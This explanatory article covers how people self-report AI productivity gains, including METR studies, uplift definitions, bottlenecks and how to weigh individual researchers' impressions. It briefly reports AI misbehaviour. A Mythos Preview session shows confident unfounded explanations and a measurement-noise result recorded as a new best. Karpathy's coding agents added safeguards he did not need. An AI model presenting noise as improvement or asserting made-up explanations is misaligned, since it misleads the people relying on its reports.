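# Self-reported assessments of AI usefulness: what they can show and how they are biased

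## What a self-reported assessment of AI usefulness is

A self-reported assessment of AI usefulness is a person's own estimate of how much an AI system helps with their work. In an experiment in early 2025, AI tools increased the time sixteen experienced programmers took on their tasks by 19%, but the programmers estimated afterwards that the tools had reduced it by 20% (Becker, Rush et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

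The experiment by Becker and Rush, who work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also relied on self-reports, because the programmers logged their own hours on each task. But logging hours only requires people to record what happened, while estimating how much AI helped also requires them to guess how the same work would have gone without it. The experiment could compare logged hours instead of relying on that guess, because a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

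### From a passing remark to a questionnaire

The loosest kind of self-report is the vibe check, an informal judgment of how good or useful an AI system is, which a person forms by using it rather than by running a fixed test. Software developers use the phrase for running a few inputs through an application and judging the output by eye. Haldar uses it this way in *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, and regards large panels of human raters as the same exercise at scale. Some researchers use "vibes" more narrowly. Dunlap and colleagues, who built the comparison tool *VibeCheck* in 2024, use the word for traits such as tone, formatting and writing style, which people can mistake for usefulness. Thane Ruthenis, quoted in Willison (2025), warned that a better personality easily inflates vibe checks of how smart a model feels.

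*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) formally defines vibe-testing as a practice in which people adapt both the tasks they try and the criteria they use to judge a model's answers to their own needs. Two people can therefore test the same two models, prefer different ones, and both be right about which is better for their own work.

A vibe check is a remark about a model's usefulness that answers no fixed question and often includes no number. For example, a researcher might tell colleagues, after a day with a new model, that it now does most of her debugging. The programmer who blogs as lmorchard gave another in a post with the same title as the METR paper. He compared the trial's result with a month of AI-assisted coding and wrote that the result "directly contradicts my experience".

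In a staff poll, an AI company asks its employees how much more productive a model makes them and publishes a summary, usually in a system card, the document on capabilities and risks that accompanies a new model. These polls have been small. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported some with fewer than 20 respondents and one, run over Slack, with 130.

A designed questionnaire goes further by checking whether answers are consistent. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asked each of them the central question in several different wordings, compared their answers, and discarded 10 respondents whose answers were too inconsistent to use. These checks clarify what the question means and catch careless replies, but they cannot supply the missing half of the comparison. METR concedes that it has few ways to test whether consistent perceptions match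 reality.

### Why people use them

One reason is cost. Becker and colleagues paid sixteen programmers $150 an hour for a total of roughly 490 hours of work, or about $74,000, not counting the researchers' own time. About 70% of the participants in METR's questionnaire received an average of $200 each, or about $49,000 in total, but they included researchers, academics, students, founders and managers as well as software engineers. A poll in a company chat channel costs almost nothing and can be finished in a day.

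Trials are also getting harder to run. In an update to its experiments, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of developers were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, and the trial cannot measure its effect on them. METR therefore concluded that its newer estimate was likely to be a lower bound, though a questionnaire can still cover the withheld tasks.

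Some practitioners think informal impressions are good enough. Olshansky argues in *Vibe checks are all you need* that rigorous evaluation matters for the last 1% of cases and a vibe check is enough for the rest, citing early spam filtering at Twitter and mixed-reality software at Magic Leap as precedents. In both cases, a person could look at the output and see whether it was right. A working week has no comparable output that shows how much time a model saved, so the argument applies much better to judging a model's answers than to judging the time it saves.

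Coverage is a stronger reason than cost, because much of what people do at work does not fit a benchmark's fixed tasks and scoring method. The journalist Benj Edwards complained in July 2024 that benchmarks do not convey the subjective experience of using a language model (quoted in Willison, 2024). Users seem to agree. Of the 51 people Itzhak and colleagues surveyed, 82% had vibe-tested models and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure, they most often chose fit with their own workflow and style. The respondents were volunteers from social media, and nearly all used AI daily, so the percentages describe enthusiasts.

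The same paper includes a better test of whether the feeling is well founded. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote standard coding problems to suit four kinds of user, from beginner to advanced, and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. In the comparison between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and its smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the win rate for the beginner rose from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the personalised ones. It was 6% on a control rewrite that changed the wording without personalising it. Using models as judges instead of beginners limits what the experiment can show about real users, but it gives some reason to think that a user's impression can differ from a benchmark score without being a mistake.

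Benchmarks can also stop revealing the weaknesses of the most capable models. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model exceeded top human performance thresholds on its whole suite of automated research tasks, so the suite could no longer show where the model fell short. Staff still named weaknesses, such as managing an ambiguous task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, and taste. Asking colleagues is an easy way to learn about such weaknesses, which seem hard to score automatically.

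Finally, some models, such as Mythos Preview, never reach the public, so outsiders cannot run trials or benchmarks on them. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called Anthropic's staff poll "approximately the only direct public evidence" of how much the model was speeding up work there. It criticised how little Anthropic had disclosed about the poll, but argued that carefully collecting the views of employees, managers and leadership is one of the best available ways to measure such an effect. A company can also let outsiders test a model, so how much the public depends on staff opinion varies between releases. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cited external testing by METR alongside the company's own assessment.

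### Who relies on them

AI developers use self-reported assessments of usefulness in decisions about safety. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that could replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate progress, roughly by compressing two years of AI research into one. Its task suite was no longer informative for Mythos Preview, and its main stated reason for placing the model below the threshold was that employees had used it extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic described this as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and on watching research, and admitted that the basis was hard to make clear to others. It published examples of the model's failures in support, but the basis for the decision was still much closer to an informal impression than to a measurement.

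Forecasters use the numbers more directly. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies its preferred basis for predicting when AI will automate coding. Much of its evidence for how fast that speedup is growing came from Anthropic's staff surveys.

Employers also have an interest in these reports because they pay for the tools, but there is less evidence on how employers use them. METR recommends that future surveys ask managers and productivity researchers, because they are closer to decisions about AI spending and might give more grounded answers.

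### Uplift, bias, noise, level and trend

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a person's productivity. Someone who finishes in four hours what would have taken six without AI has an uplift of 1.5×, and an uplift of 1× means AI made no difference. The same person can have very different uplifts depending on whether productivity is measured by hours saved on a task, the value of a month's work or the pace of a whole company.

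Reports of uplift are subject to two kinds of error, bias and noise, which need different remedies. Bias pushes reports in one direction and does not shrink as more people answer. For example, if everyone forgets the time they spend correcting the AI's mistakes, the average of a thousand reports will be too high by as much as the average of ten. Noise differs from person to person and tends to cancel in an average. If two people with a true uplift of 1.5× report 1.2× and 1.8×, their average is still 1.5×.

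The level is the size of the uplift at one date, for example 1.5× in March. The trend is how the uplift changes between dates, for example from 1.5× in March to 2× in September. A person can be wrong about the level but still be right about the trend.

### Converting percentages into multipliers

People report the effect of AI as time saved, as extra output or as a multiplier, and the same percentage means different things in each case. Becker and colleagues measured the percentage change in completion time, which is the time with AI divided by the time without it, minus one. To turn that change into an uplift, add it to one and take the reciprocal:

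uplift = 1 ÷ (1 + change in time)

A 20% time saving is a change of −0.20, so the uplift is 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25×. For a percentage gain in productivity, the uplift is 1 plus the gain.

| Phrase | Time with AI, if the work takes 1 hour without it | Uplift | Uplift minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% less time" | 0.80 hours | 1.25× | 0.25 |
| "24% less time" | 0.76 hours | 1.32× | 0.32 |
| "19% more time" | 1.19 hours | 0.84× | −0.16 |
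| "50% less time" | 0.50 hours | 2× | 1.00 |
| "100% gain" | 0.50 hours | 2× | 1.00 |

Reductions in time and increases in speed are sometimes confused in practice. Before they started work, the programmers in the 2025 trial forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. METR's 2026 survey gave the perceived uplift in that trial as about 32%, which is the same forecast expressed as an increase in speed. Becker and colleagues call a reduction in time a "speedup" and acknowledge in a footnote that this is a mild abuse of language, since the word properly refers to a rate.

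It is sometimes unclear whether a published percentage measures time saved or added productivity. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quoted an earlier Anthropic poll, in which employees estimated their productivity uplift at between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%. The commenter read the mean as 2.52×. The percentages must measure added productivity, because nobody can save more than 100% of the time a task takes. The commenter then compared 2.52× with the later figure of 4× and called the newer model 59% better. But the gain above no effect rises from 1.52 to 3, which is nearly double. AI Futures Project also measures the gain this way, as uplift minus one, when it estimates how fast uplift doubles.

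The same results can look like a speedup or a slowdown depending on how they are averaged. If two tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for one and doubles it for the other, the average time rises from 1 hour to 1.25, a 25% slowdown. But the uplifts are 2× and 0.5×, and their average is 1.25×, which looks like a 25% speedup. The two averages disagree because the reciprocal of an average is not the average of the reciprocals. Becker and colleagues make a related point about the expert forecasts they collected. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. Here it is the square root of 2 × 0.5, or 1×, whether one averages the uplifts or the ratios of time with AI to time without it.

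Suppose a company polls twenty of its engineers and they report an average uplift of 2×, up from 1.5× six months earlier. The accuracy of this figure depends on how well the engineers can imagine their work without AI, so to interpret it we need to know how far the true uplift is likely to be from 2×. Polling two thousand people instead of twenty would reduce the noise but not the bias. Even if 2× is far too high, the rise from 1.5× may be roughly right, depending on how much the bias changed between the two polls.

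## The different quantities people may be estimating

Two engineers who do identical work with identical help from AI could report different uplifts in the same poll, and both could be right. One might estimate how much faster she does the tasks she has always done. The other might estimate how long everything he finished last week would have taken without AI, including a few things he would otherwise never have attempted. Their manager might ignore hours and estimate how much more their work is worth.

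### Three measures of one person's uplift

In May 2026, METR named each of these quantities. "Old tasks" are what a person would do in a typical day before AI was available, such as an average workday in 2021. "New tasks" are what the same person chooses to do once AI is an option, whether or not they involve AI.

uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time the old tasks take with AI

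uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks take without AI ÷ time the new tasks take with AI

uplift in value = value of the new tasks ÷ value of the old tasks

The uplifts on old and new tasks are both speed uplifts, because each compares how long one fixed list of tasks takes with and without AI. Value uplift allows the list to change. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) defines all three in symbols. Let t₀ and t₁ be the hours a task takes without and with AI, let x₀ and x₁ be how many of each task the person chooses to do without and with AI, and let u(x) be the value of the whole set x. Summing over all tasks, the uplift on old tasks is Σt₀x₀ ÷ Σt₁x₀, the uplift on new tasks is Σt₀x₁ ÷ Σt₁x₁, and the uplift in value is u(x₁) ÷ u(x₀). When value has no natural unit such as revenue or papers produced, the paper measures it in hours, based on how much longer the person would have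 to work without AI to achieve something equally valuable.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Each takes her an hour, and without AI she writes four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still splits her day evenly between the two, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

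Her old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new tasks take eight hours but would take twelve without AI, a gain of 50%. Calculating the gain in value requires a rule for what her work is worth, and METR uses the square root of documents × pull requests. Under this rule, her work has value only if she produces some of both, and extra pull requests only partly make up for missing documents. The value of her day rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%. She could truthfully report any of the three figures.

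In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. The engineer splits her day evenly between the two, so she used to write four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now writes four of each.

| | Pull requests 2× faster | Pull requests 5× faster |
|---|---|---|
| Day's work without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
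| Day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 ÷ 6 hours = 1.33× (+33%) | 8 ÷ 4.8 hours = 1.67× (+67%) |
| Uplift in value | 5.66 ÷ 4 = 1.41× (+41%) | 4 ÷ 1.79 = 2.24× (+124%) |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 ÷ 8 hours = 1.5× (+50%) | 24 ÷ 8 hours = 3× (+200%) |

The highest and lowest answers are 17 percentage points apart in the milder example and 133 points apart in the extreme one. The more unevenly AI speeds up different tasks, the more the answer depends on the question, which also makes it harder to compare answers from different years.

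### Why value lies between the two speeds

In both examples the value uplift falls between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that under certain assumptions it always does, and the milder example shows why. With AI the engineer could finish her old tasks in six hours, so in eight hours she could do a third more of everything and produce a third more value. She chooses four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much, and her value uplift is at least 1.33×.

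The upper limit comes from the choice she made before AI. Her new tasks would have taken twelve hours then, so she could have done two thirds of them in an eight-hour day. She chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so those must have been worth at least two thirds as much as her new output. Her new output is therefore worth at most 1.5 times her old output.

Economists know this result from the study of price indices, and METR traces it to a 1924 paper by Konüs. If we treat hours as money and tasks as goods, AI lowers some prices, and the value uplift measures how much further a shopper's money now goes. A statistician can estimate this by pricing the basket of goods people bought either before or after prices changed. Pricing the old basket leaves out the benefit of switching to goods that became cheaper, while pricing the new one exaggerates the benefit because it assumes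 people would have bought the same things at the old prices.

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the example of an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. For someone who spent almost nothing on gold before, the gain is negligible when measured by the basket of goods he used to buy. But suppose he now buys many things made of gold because it is so cheap, and spends 1% of his income on them. That much gold would have cost his entire income at the old price, so the invention has roughly doubled what he can afford when measured by the new basket.

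The proof assumes that people know how much time AI saves on each task, that they divide their time to maximise value, and that doing twice as much of everything is twice as valuable. The first assumption is doubtful, because the programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their speed. METR adds that people may use a tool now because they expect to get better at it, that employers find it hard to give staff the right incentives, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks. It warns that such factors could reverse the order.

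For example, suppose AI halves the time for documents and doesn't speed up pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and spends seven of her eight hours on pull requests. She now writes two documents and seven pull requests. With AI, her old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33×. Her new tasks would take nine hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.13×. By METR's rule, the value of her day falls from 4 to √14, or 3.74, so her value uplift is 0.94×.

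### Work people do only because AI made it cheap

When people take on work that was not worth their time before, the uplift on these new tasks can exceed the uplift in value by any amount. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task". Cunningham compares it to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota, rather than making all cars cheaper. A driver who buys the Cadillac at that price gains less than the difference between the two prices, because he would never have paid the higher one.

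Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the Opus 4.5 model could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier tools had reduced the effort, but not enough for him to bother. An app that would once have taken months now takes minutes, which can feel like an enormous increase in productivity. But he had built almost no personal software before, which suggests that the apps were worth little to him compared with the effort they used to take.

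People's choices also put rough limits on what such a task is worth. Cunningham imagines using ChatGPT to do literature reviews in five minutes a day that would take eight hours by hand. Measured by time saved, he now does sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day, an uplift of about 2×. If he never did these reviews before, they were presumably worth less to him than eight hours of other work. Since he does them now, they are presumably worth at least five minutes. His value uplift could therefore be from just above 1× to just below 2×, and only his own view of what the reviews are worth can narrow that range.

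Some of this new work may be very valuable. A biologist who cannot program, for example, might have skipped an important analysis because learning to do it would have taken a year. METR acknowledged in its 2026 survey that measures of speed can miss how AI makes higher-value tasks possible. So it would be a mistake either to dismiss all the work people do only with AI or to value it at the number of hours it would have taken without AI.

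Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times more productive while national output and productivity have grown only modestly. This is plausible, but the same mismatch would appear if workers overestimated their time savings or if the rest of the economy were slow to adopt AI.

Confusing old tasks with new ones can also affect estimates that do not rely on asking workers. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They combined an 80% time saving, estimated from chatbot conversations, with the share of ordinary work for which people regularly use Claude, about 11%. METR objects that the time saving comes from new tasks while the share describes old ones. People bring Claude the parts of their work where it helps most, so although it might make translating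 one paragraph five times faster, it may not speed up everything a translator used to do by as much. METR therefore thinks the 17% estimate is probably too high.

### Measuring a whole company

The word "productivity" is just as ambiguous when forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up a whole company. In the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's staff poll, Ryan Greenblatt distinguished four things a claim of company-wide uplift might mean.

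| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to get as much done as it does now? |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times larger would the company have to be, with similar staff and no AI, to get as much done as it does now? |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
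| Share of work done by AI | How much of the work, such as lines of code, did AI produce? |

Current work acceleration is the uplift on new tasks for a whole company, so Cadillac tasks inflate it. Serial labor acceleration is closer to value uplift, because it is the extra speed that would make up for losing AI, and people could use that speed however they like. The speedup applies to everything they do, including meetings and thinking.

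These two measures could give very different results for the same company. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that at the start of April AI was as useful to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times faster. But he thought their current work might take 3 to 20 times as long without AI, partly because they had moved towards lower-value tasks where AI helps a lot and had taken on tasks they lacked the skills to do alone. He also thought that AI-assisted code was generally sloppier and less well understood, which a count of hours saved can easily miss. Both figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, rewording the question could multiply the reported uplift several times.

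The share of work done by AI is especially hard to convert into an uplift. Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code, and writing code used to take up 30% of the engineers' time. Even if the AI's share now took none of their time, they would save 27% of their total time. That is an uplift of about 1.37×, not the 10× one might infer from the engineers writing only a tenth of the code. In practice they would save less, because they also have to learn enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do.

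Greenblatt considers parallel acceleration much less useful than the same amount of serial acceleration. A programmer who works twice as fast finishes a ten-day project in five days. Two programmers at normal speed have to divide the project, explain their parts to each other and wait wherever one part depends on another, so they will probably need more than five days.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, express this loss as an exponent below one. With an exponent of 0.7, five times as many staff work about 3.1 times as fast (5^0.7). With an exponent of 0.3, fifty times as many staff work only about 3.2 times as fast. Their comparison of imaginary AI companies in effect uses 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. These values are assumptions, not measurements of real companies.

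We can also use the exponent to convert a speedup into a number of staff. If AI makes a company 1.6 times as fast, matching that speed without AI would take about twice as many staff at an exponent of 0.7, and nearly five times as many at 0.3. People asked how many copies of themselves would replace their AI tools should therefore give a higher number than people asked about time. METR expected this pattern in its survey but did not clearly find it. Respondents may have overlooked the cost of coordination, or they may have imagined so few copies that coordinating them would be easy.

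### Bottlenecks

A company can speed up by much less than its employees do. Suppose a company can write the code for ten experiments a week, run twelve, and check the results of fifteen. It completes ten. AI then makes the programmers four times as fast, and each truthfully reports an uplift of 4×. The company can now write the code for forty experiments a week but still has only enough computers to run twelve, so its output rises by 20%.

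The same thing happens within one person's working day. Suppose AI makes tasks that take up a share s of someone's time β times faster, and the person has to keep doing all tasks in the same proportions. Cunningham gives the resulting uplift as:

uplift = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ β)

If a researcher spends half her time coding and AI makes coding eight times faster, her overall uplift is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.78×. However fast the coding becomes, her uplift cannot reach 2×, because the other half of her work still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

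The main reply is that the laboratory can move people and money to the new bottleneck. It can ask programmers to make its experiments use less computing power, or spend money on computers instead of hiring more programmers. It may also find that it can change its old proportions, with a larger number of quick experiments partly replacing a few carefully planned ones.

How much this helps depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. If coding could replace everything else the researcher does, she could spend all her time on it and reach the full 8×. METR (2026) makes an intermediate assumption in a July note on researcher uplift, using the same kind of rule as the square root in its example of documents and pull requests. Under that assumption, if coding takes up half a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83×. Two researchers who agree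 about how much AI speeds up their coding could therefore report 1.78× and 2.83× because they disagree about how much extra code can make up for other work.

Even the share of time someone spends on a task can mislead if the question does not specify whether it means before or after AI. Cunningham considers a fivefold speedup on tasks that take up 10% of a person's time. If the 10% describes the time before AI, output rises by 8.7% when the person has to keep all tasks in fixed proportions, and by 40% when tasks can replace each other fairly easily. If it describes the time after AI, output rises by 40% in the first case and 8.7% in the second. With fixed proportions, a task that takes 10% of the day after becoming five times faster must have taken about 36% before, so the speedup applied to much more of the person's work. When tasks can replace each other fairly easily, people move towards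 the faster one, so a task that takes 10% of the day after the speedup must have taken only about 2% before.

Moving resources takes time, and some bottlenecks are hard to remove. A company may need months to reorganise its teams or obtain more computers, and a new model may move the bottleneck again before the company finishes. The company is therefore likely to stay closer to the limit set by fixed proportions than it would if it had time to adjust.

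Computing power is an important bottleneck in AI research, and Greenblatt accounts for it when he estimates how staff speedups affect AI progress. In the Redwood Research post, he guesses that if staff worked four times faster with the same computing power for experiments, research on AI methods would speed up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15×. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff would not speed up. Overall progress would then be roughly 1.75 times faster. This result depends heavily on the exponent. Values of 0.3 and 0.7, which he considers somewhat plausible, would give about 1.3× and 2.1×. By similar reasoning, he guessed that the 1.6× engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster.

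## Impressions of individual researchers

Greenblatt's 1.6× figure is one well-informed person's impression. Much of the public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research consists of such impressions, from a few people with early access to the newest models or a reputation for judging them well. The weight an impression deserves depends on how the person formed it and what they would have said if the model had been worse.

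### Careful and careless vibe checks

A careful vibe check starts with hard tasks from the tester's own work. A researcher might keep a bug that took her two days to find, a proof with a gap in it, and a dataset for which the obvious analysis is wrong. She knows the right answers, so she can check a model's work instead of judging whether it sounds right. She keeps the tasks private because a model may have learned published answers in training. When a new model comes out, she gives it the same tasks with the same instructions and writes down both its failures and its successes before reading what anyone else thinks.

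She should also rerun the old model. Testers tend to collect tasks that the previous model failed, and some of those failures were bad luck. Suppose the old model has a 50% chance of solving each of forty tasks. It fails about twenty on its first attempt, and she keeps those as her hard set. A new model of the same ability will solve about ten of the twenty, which looks like a large improvement over zero, but the old model would also solve about ten on a second attempt.

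Anthropic gave external testers an early version of Mythos Preview, which they tried on an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to find. Mythos Preview found four, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that finding four would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. They also recorded Mythos Preview's limitations, including weak judgment of its own ideas and overconfident conclusions. They warned that the problem might suit AI unusually well because it was self-contained and gave fast, clear feedback. The result may therefore not carry over to research without such feedback.

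Careless testers often mistake fluency for ability. In a session Anthropic published from its own use of Mythos Preview, an employee asked whether the company's API rejects two user messages in a row. The model correctly said no, but added an elaborate, unfounded explanation of why the employee's code worked around the supposed problem. It then reversed its answer, relying on outdated documentation. The employee asked for a test, and a single request showed that the API accepts such messages. Both explanations were detailed and confident, so a tester who judged by tone could have accepted either.

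In another session, the model was trying to make a program faster. It ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. Someone who read only the final figure would have mistaken measurement noise for an improvement of about 1.4%. Anthropic chose these sessions to illustrate the model's weaknesses, so they show what a tester can miss but not how often.

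Testers can also answer too soon. In the first week with a new model, people tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their time but that the model now does quickly. They have not yet noticed the slower tasks that will fill that time instead, so their estimates are too high. First impressions can also be too low, because using a new tool well takes practice. Asking again after a month helps with both problems.

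### How much one report should change a belief

A report supports a claim only to the extent that people are more likely to make the report when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a new model is a large advance, and an enthusiast says it is. If he says this about 90% of the models that are large advances and 60% of those that are not, his report should raise our estimate only to about 39%.

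Of a hundred such models, 30 would be large advances. He would praise 27 of those and 42 of the other 70, so his praise raises the chance that a model is a large advance from 30% to only 39% (27 of 69). A more discerning tester, who also praises 90% of large advances but only 20% of other models, would praise 27 large advances and 14 others, so her praise raises the chance to 66% (27 of 41).

If the enthusiast is disappointed, the chance falls much further than his praise would have raised it. He fails to praise 3 of the thirty large advances and 28 of the other seventy, so the chance drops to 3 in 31, or about 10%. The same calculation is shorter in odds:

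odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose an enthusiastic researcher has a 0.9 probability of praising an AI tool if it is useful and a 0.6 probability if it is not. His praise multiplies the odds that the tool is useful by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. His disappointment multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, so it is stronger evidence than his praise. For a sceptic who rarely praises anything, praise can be the more informative answer.

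| Reporter | Praises large advances | Praises other models | Chance of a large advance after praise | Chance after disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Discerning tester | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| Sceptic | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |

An enthusiast's disappointment is more informative than his praise, but less informative than a discerning tester's disappointment, because the enthusiast is harder to disappoint, even with a poor model.

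Nobody knows these percentages, and the best guide to them is what the person said about earlier models. Someone who called each of the last five releases a breakthrough probably praises most models, unless all five really were breakthroughs. How the report reached us also matters. If a hundred discerning people try a model and only the three most impressed write about it, we will read praise whether or not the model is a large advance, so the praise tells us almost nothing about whether it is one.

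### Estimates for whole companies

Late in 2024, AI Futures Project asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up their company's progress on AI methods. They estimated about 1.1× to 1.2×. A slightly longer list of answers, which ran to March 2025, had a median of 1.2× and a maximum of 2×.

The forecasters suspected that even 1.1× to 1.2× was too high. They thought researchers weren't accounting enough for the difference between faster staff and faster progress, and at least two respondents seemed not to understand that difference. The forecasters' own figure for December 2024 was 1.05×, although it used a slightly later baseline.

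One reader of their forecast thought the true speedup was closer to 2×. His evidence included a former physicist who said she often got 2 to 10 times as much research done, and the head of an 80-person engineering company who said engineering was no longer a bottleneck. The physicist's estimate included many projects she would not otherwise have taken on, so it probably overstates her gain in value. The head of a company has investors and a board to impress, and might well have said the same if the gains had been small. Most developers who answered an earlier, more general question about their productivity on the LessWrong forum reported much smaller gains.

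Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a lower estimate than one might expect from someone in his position. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were giving "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier, which he said was too little to notice. He did not define "total factor speed up", but he was explaining why no AI company had pulled ahead of the others, so he probably meant the pace of a whole company's progress. Individual employees could have sped up much more at the same time.

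Amodei's two figures imply that the gain tripled or quadrupled in six months, but he gave both in the same conversation, so the trend is wrong if he misremembered the earlier one. They are also hard to reconcile with the answers from late 2024, when researchers reported a gain of 0.1 to 0.2, because his figure for about nine months later was 0.05. The questions differed, and the companies may have too, but informed people can evidently disagree by a factor of two to four about a small effect.

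Patel also asked Amodei how he could be sure, given that the programmers in the 2025 trial had felt faster while working more slowly. Amodei answered that the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous. He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it saw the results every few months when it launched a model. Patel replied that rival companies kept overtaking one another, which would be surprising if the best coding tools gave their owner a large advantage. Amodei answered that the advantage had only recently become large enough to matter.

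The argument from pressure is weak. People under pressure have a reason to look for tools that help, but they still do not know how long last week's work would have taken without those tools. Model launches are better evidence because they are real output, but they also depend on hiring and computing power, as Anthropic points out in discussing how to measure AI's contribution to its own progress.

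Amodei's statement that AI tools help is weak evidence that they do, because the head of a company that sells them would probably say so whether or not it was true. The modest size of his estimate is more informative, because he had a commercial reason to give a larger one. But he also had a reason to keep it low, because a doubling of the pace of progress is a threshold in his company's safety policy.

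### Andrej Karpathy's change of view

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, gave two very different accounts of coding agents within about three months. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents could not yet do the work of an employee or intern, because "they just don't work". He had recently spent just over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a simple version of ChatGPT. He tried agents on it and found them "not net useful".

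Karpathy's program trains a model on eight chips at once, and the chips have to share their results. He had written his own routine for this, but he said the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added safeguards he did not need and used outdated functions. He found them useful for routine code and for rewriting one component in Rust, a programming language he knew less well. For that component, he had a working version in another language to compare against and tests to catch mistakes. He preferred autocomplete for most of his own code.

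By late January 2026, Andrej Karpathy had written that agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December, as reported in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. He called it "easily the biggest change to my basic coding workflow in 2 decades", as quoted in ShiftMag's *Andrej Karpathy Admits Software Development Has Changed for Good*. According to the blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, he wrote 80% of his code by hand in November and had agents generate 80% of it in December.

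Karpathy's praise of coding agents is better evidence than most praise because he had recently criticised them in detail while using them every day, so his opinion evidently depended on how well they worked. The same blog post quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who also saw a sudden improvement in December. His remark is weaker evidence because OpenAI sells a coding agent.

Karpathy was not describing quite the same thing in his two accounts, however. Willison (2025) pointed out that in October Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee, which was not Willison's own definition. The January note was about how Karpathy wrote code, and an agent can write most of a programmer's code without being able to replace an intern. His complaints about nanochat are easier to compare with the January note, but he had described nanochat as unusual code that suited agents badly. Some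 of the change in his assessment could have come from working on different projects or from getting better at using agents.

The January note also contains no estimate of uplift. The move from 20% to 80% describes who wrote the code, which is hard to convert into time saved. According to the summary in Code with Andrea (2026), Karpathy thought the main effect was being able to do things that would not have been worth coding before, not just speed. In June he made a similar point about Claude Fable 5, describing how he asked for single-use apps and much larger sets of tests (quoted in Willison, 2026). His view had lasted well beyond a first week of enthusiasm, but much of what he valued was new work, and hours saved are a poor measure of its value.

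Karpathy's later praise may also deserve less weight than his January note. He told the investor Sarah Guo that when agents fail, it largely feels like "a skill issue" on the user's part (Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, Autoresearch and the Loopy Era of AI* is an unofficial transcript of their conversation). He may often be right, but someone who blames himself whenever a tool fails will keep praising it even when it is at fault, so his praise tells us less about the tool.

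### Early claims about Mythos Preview

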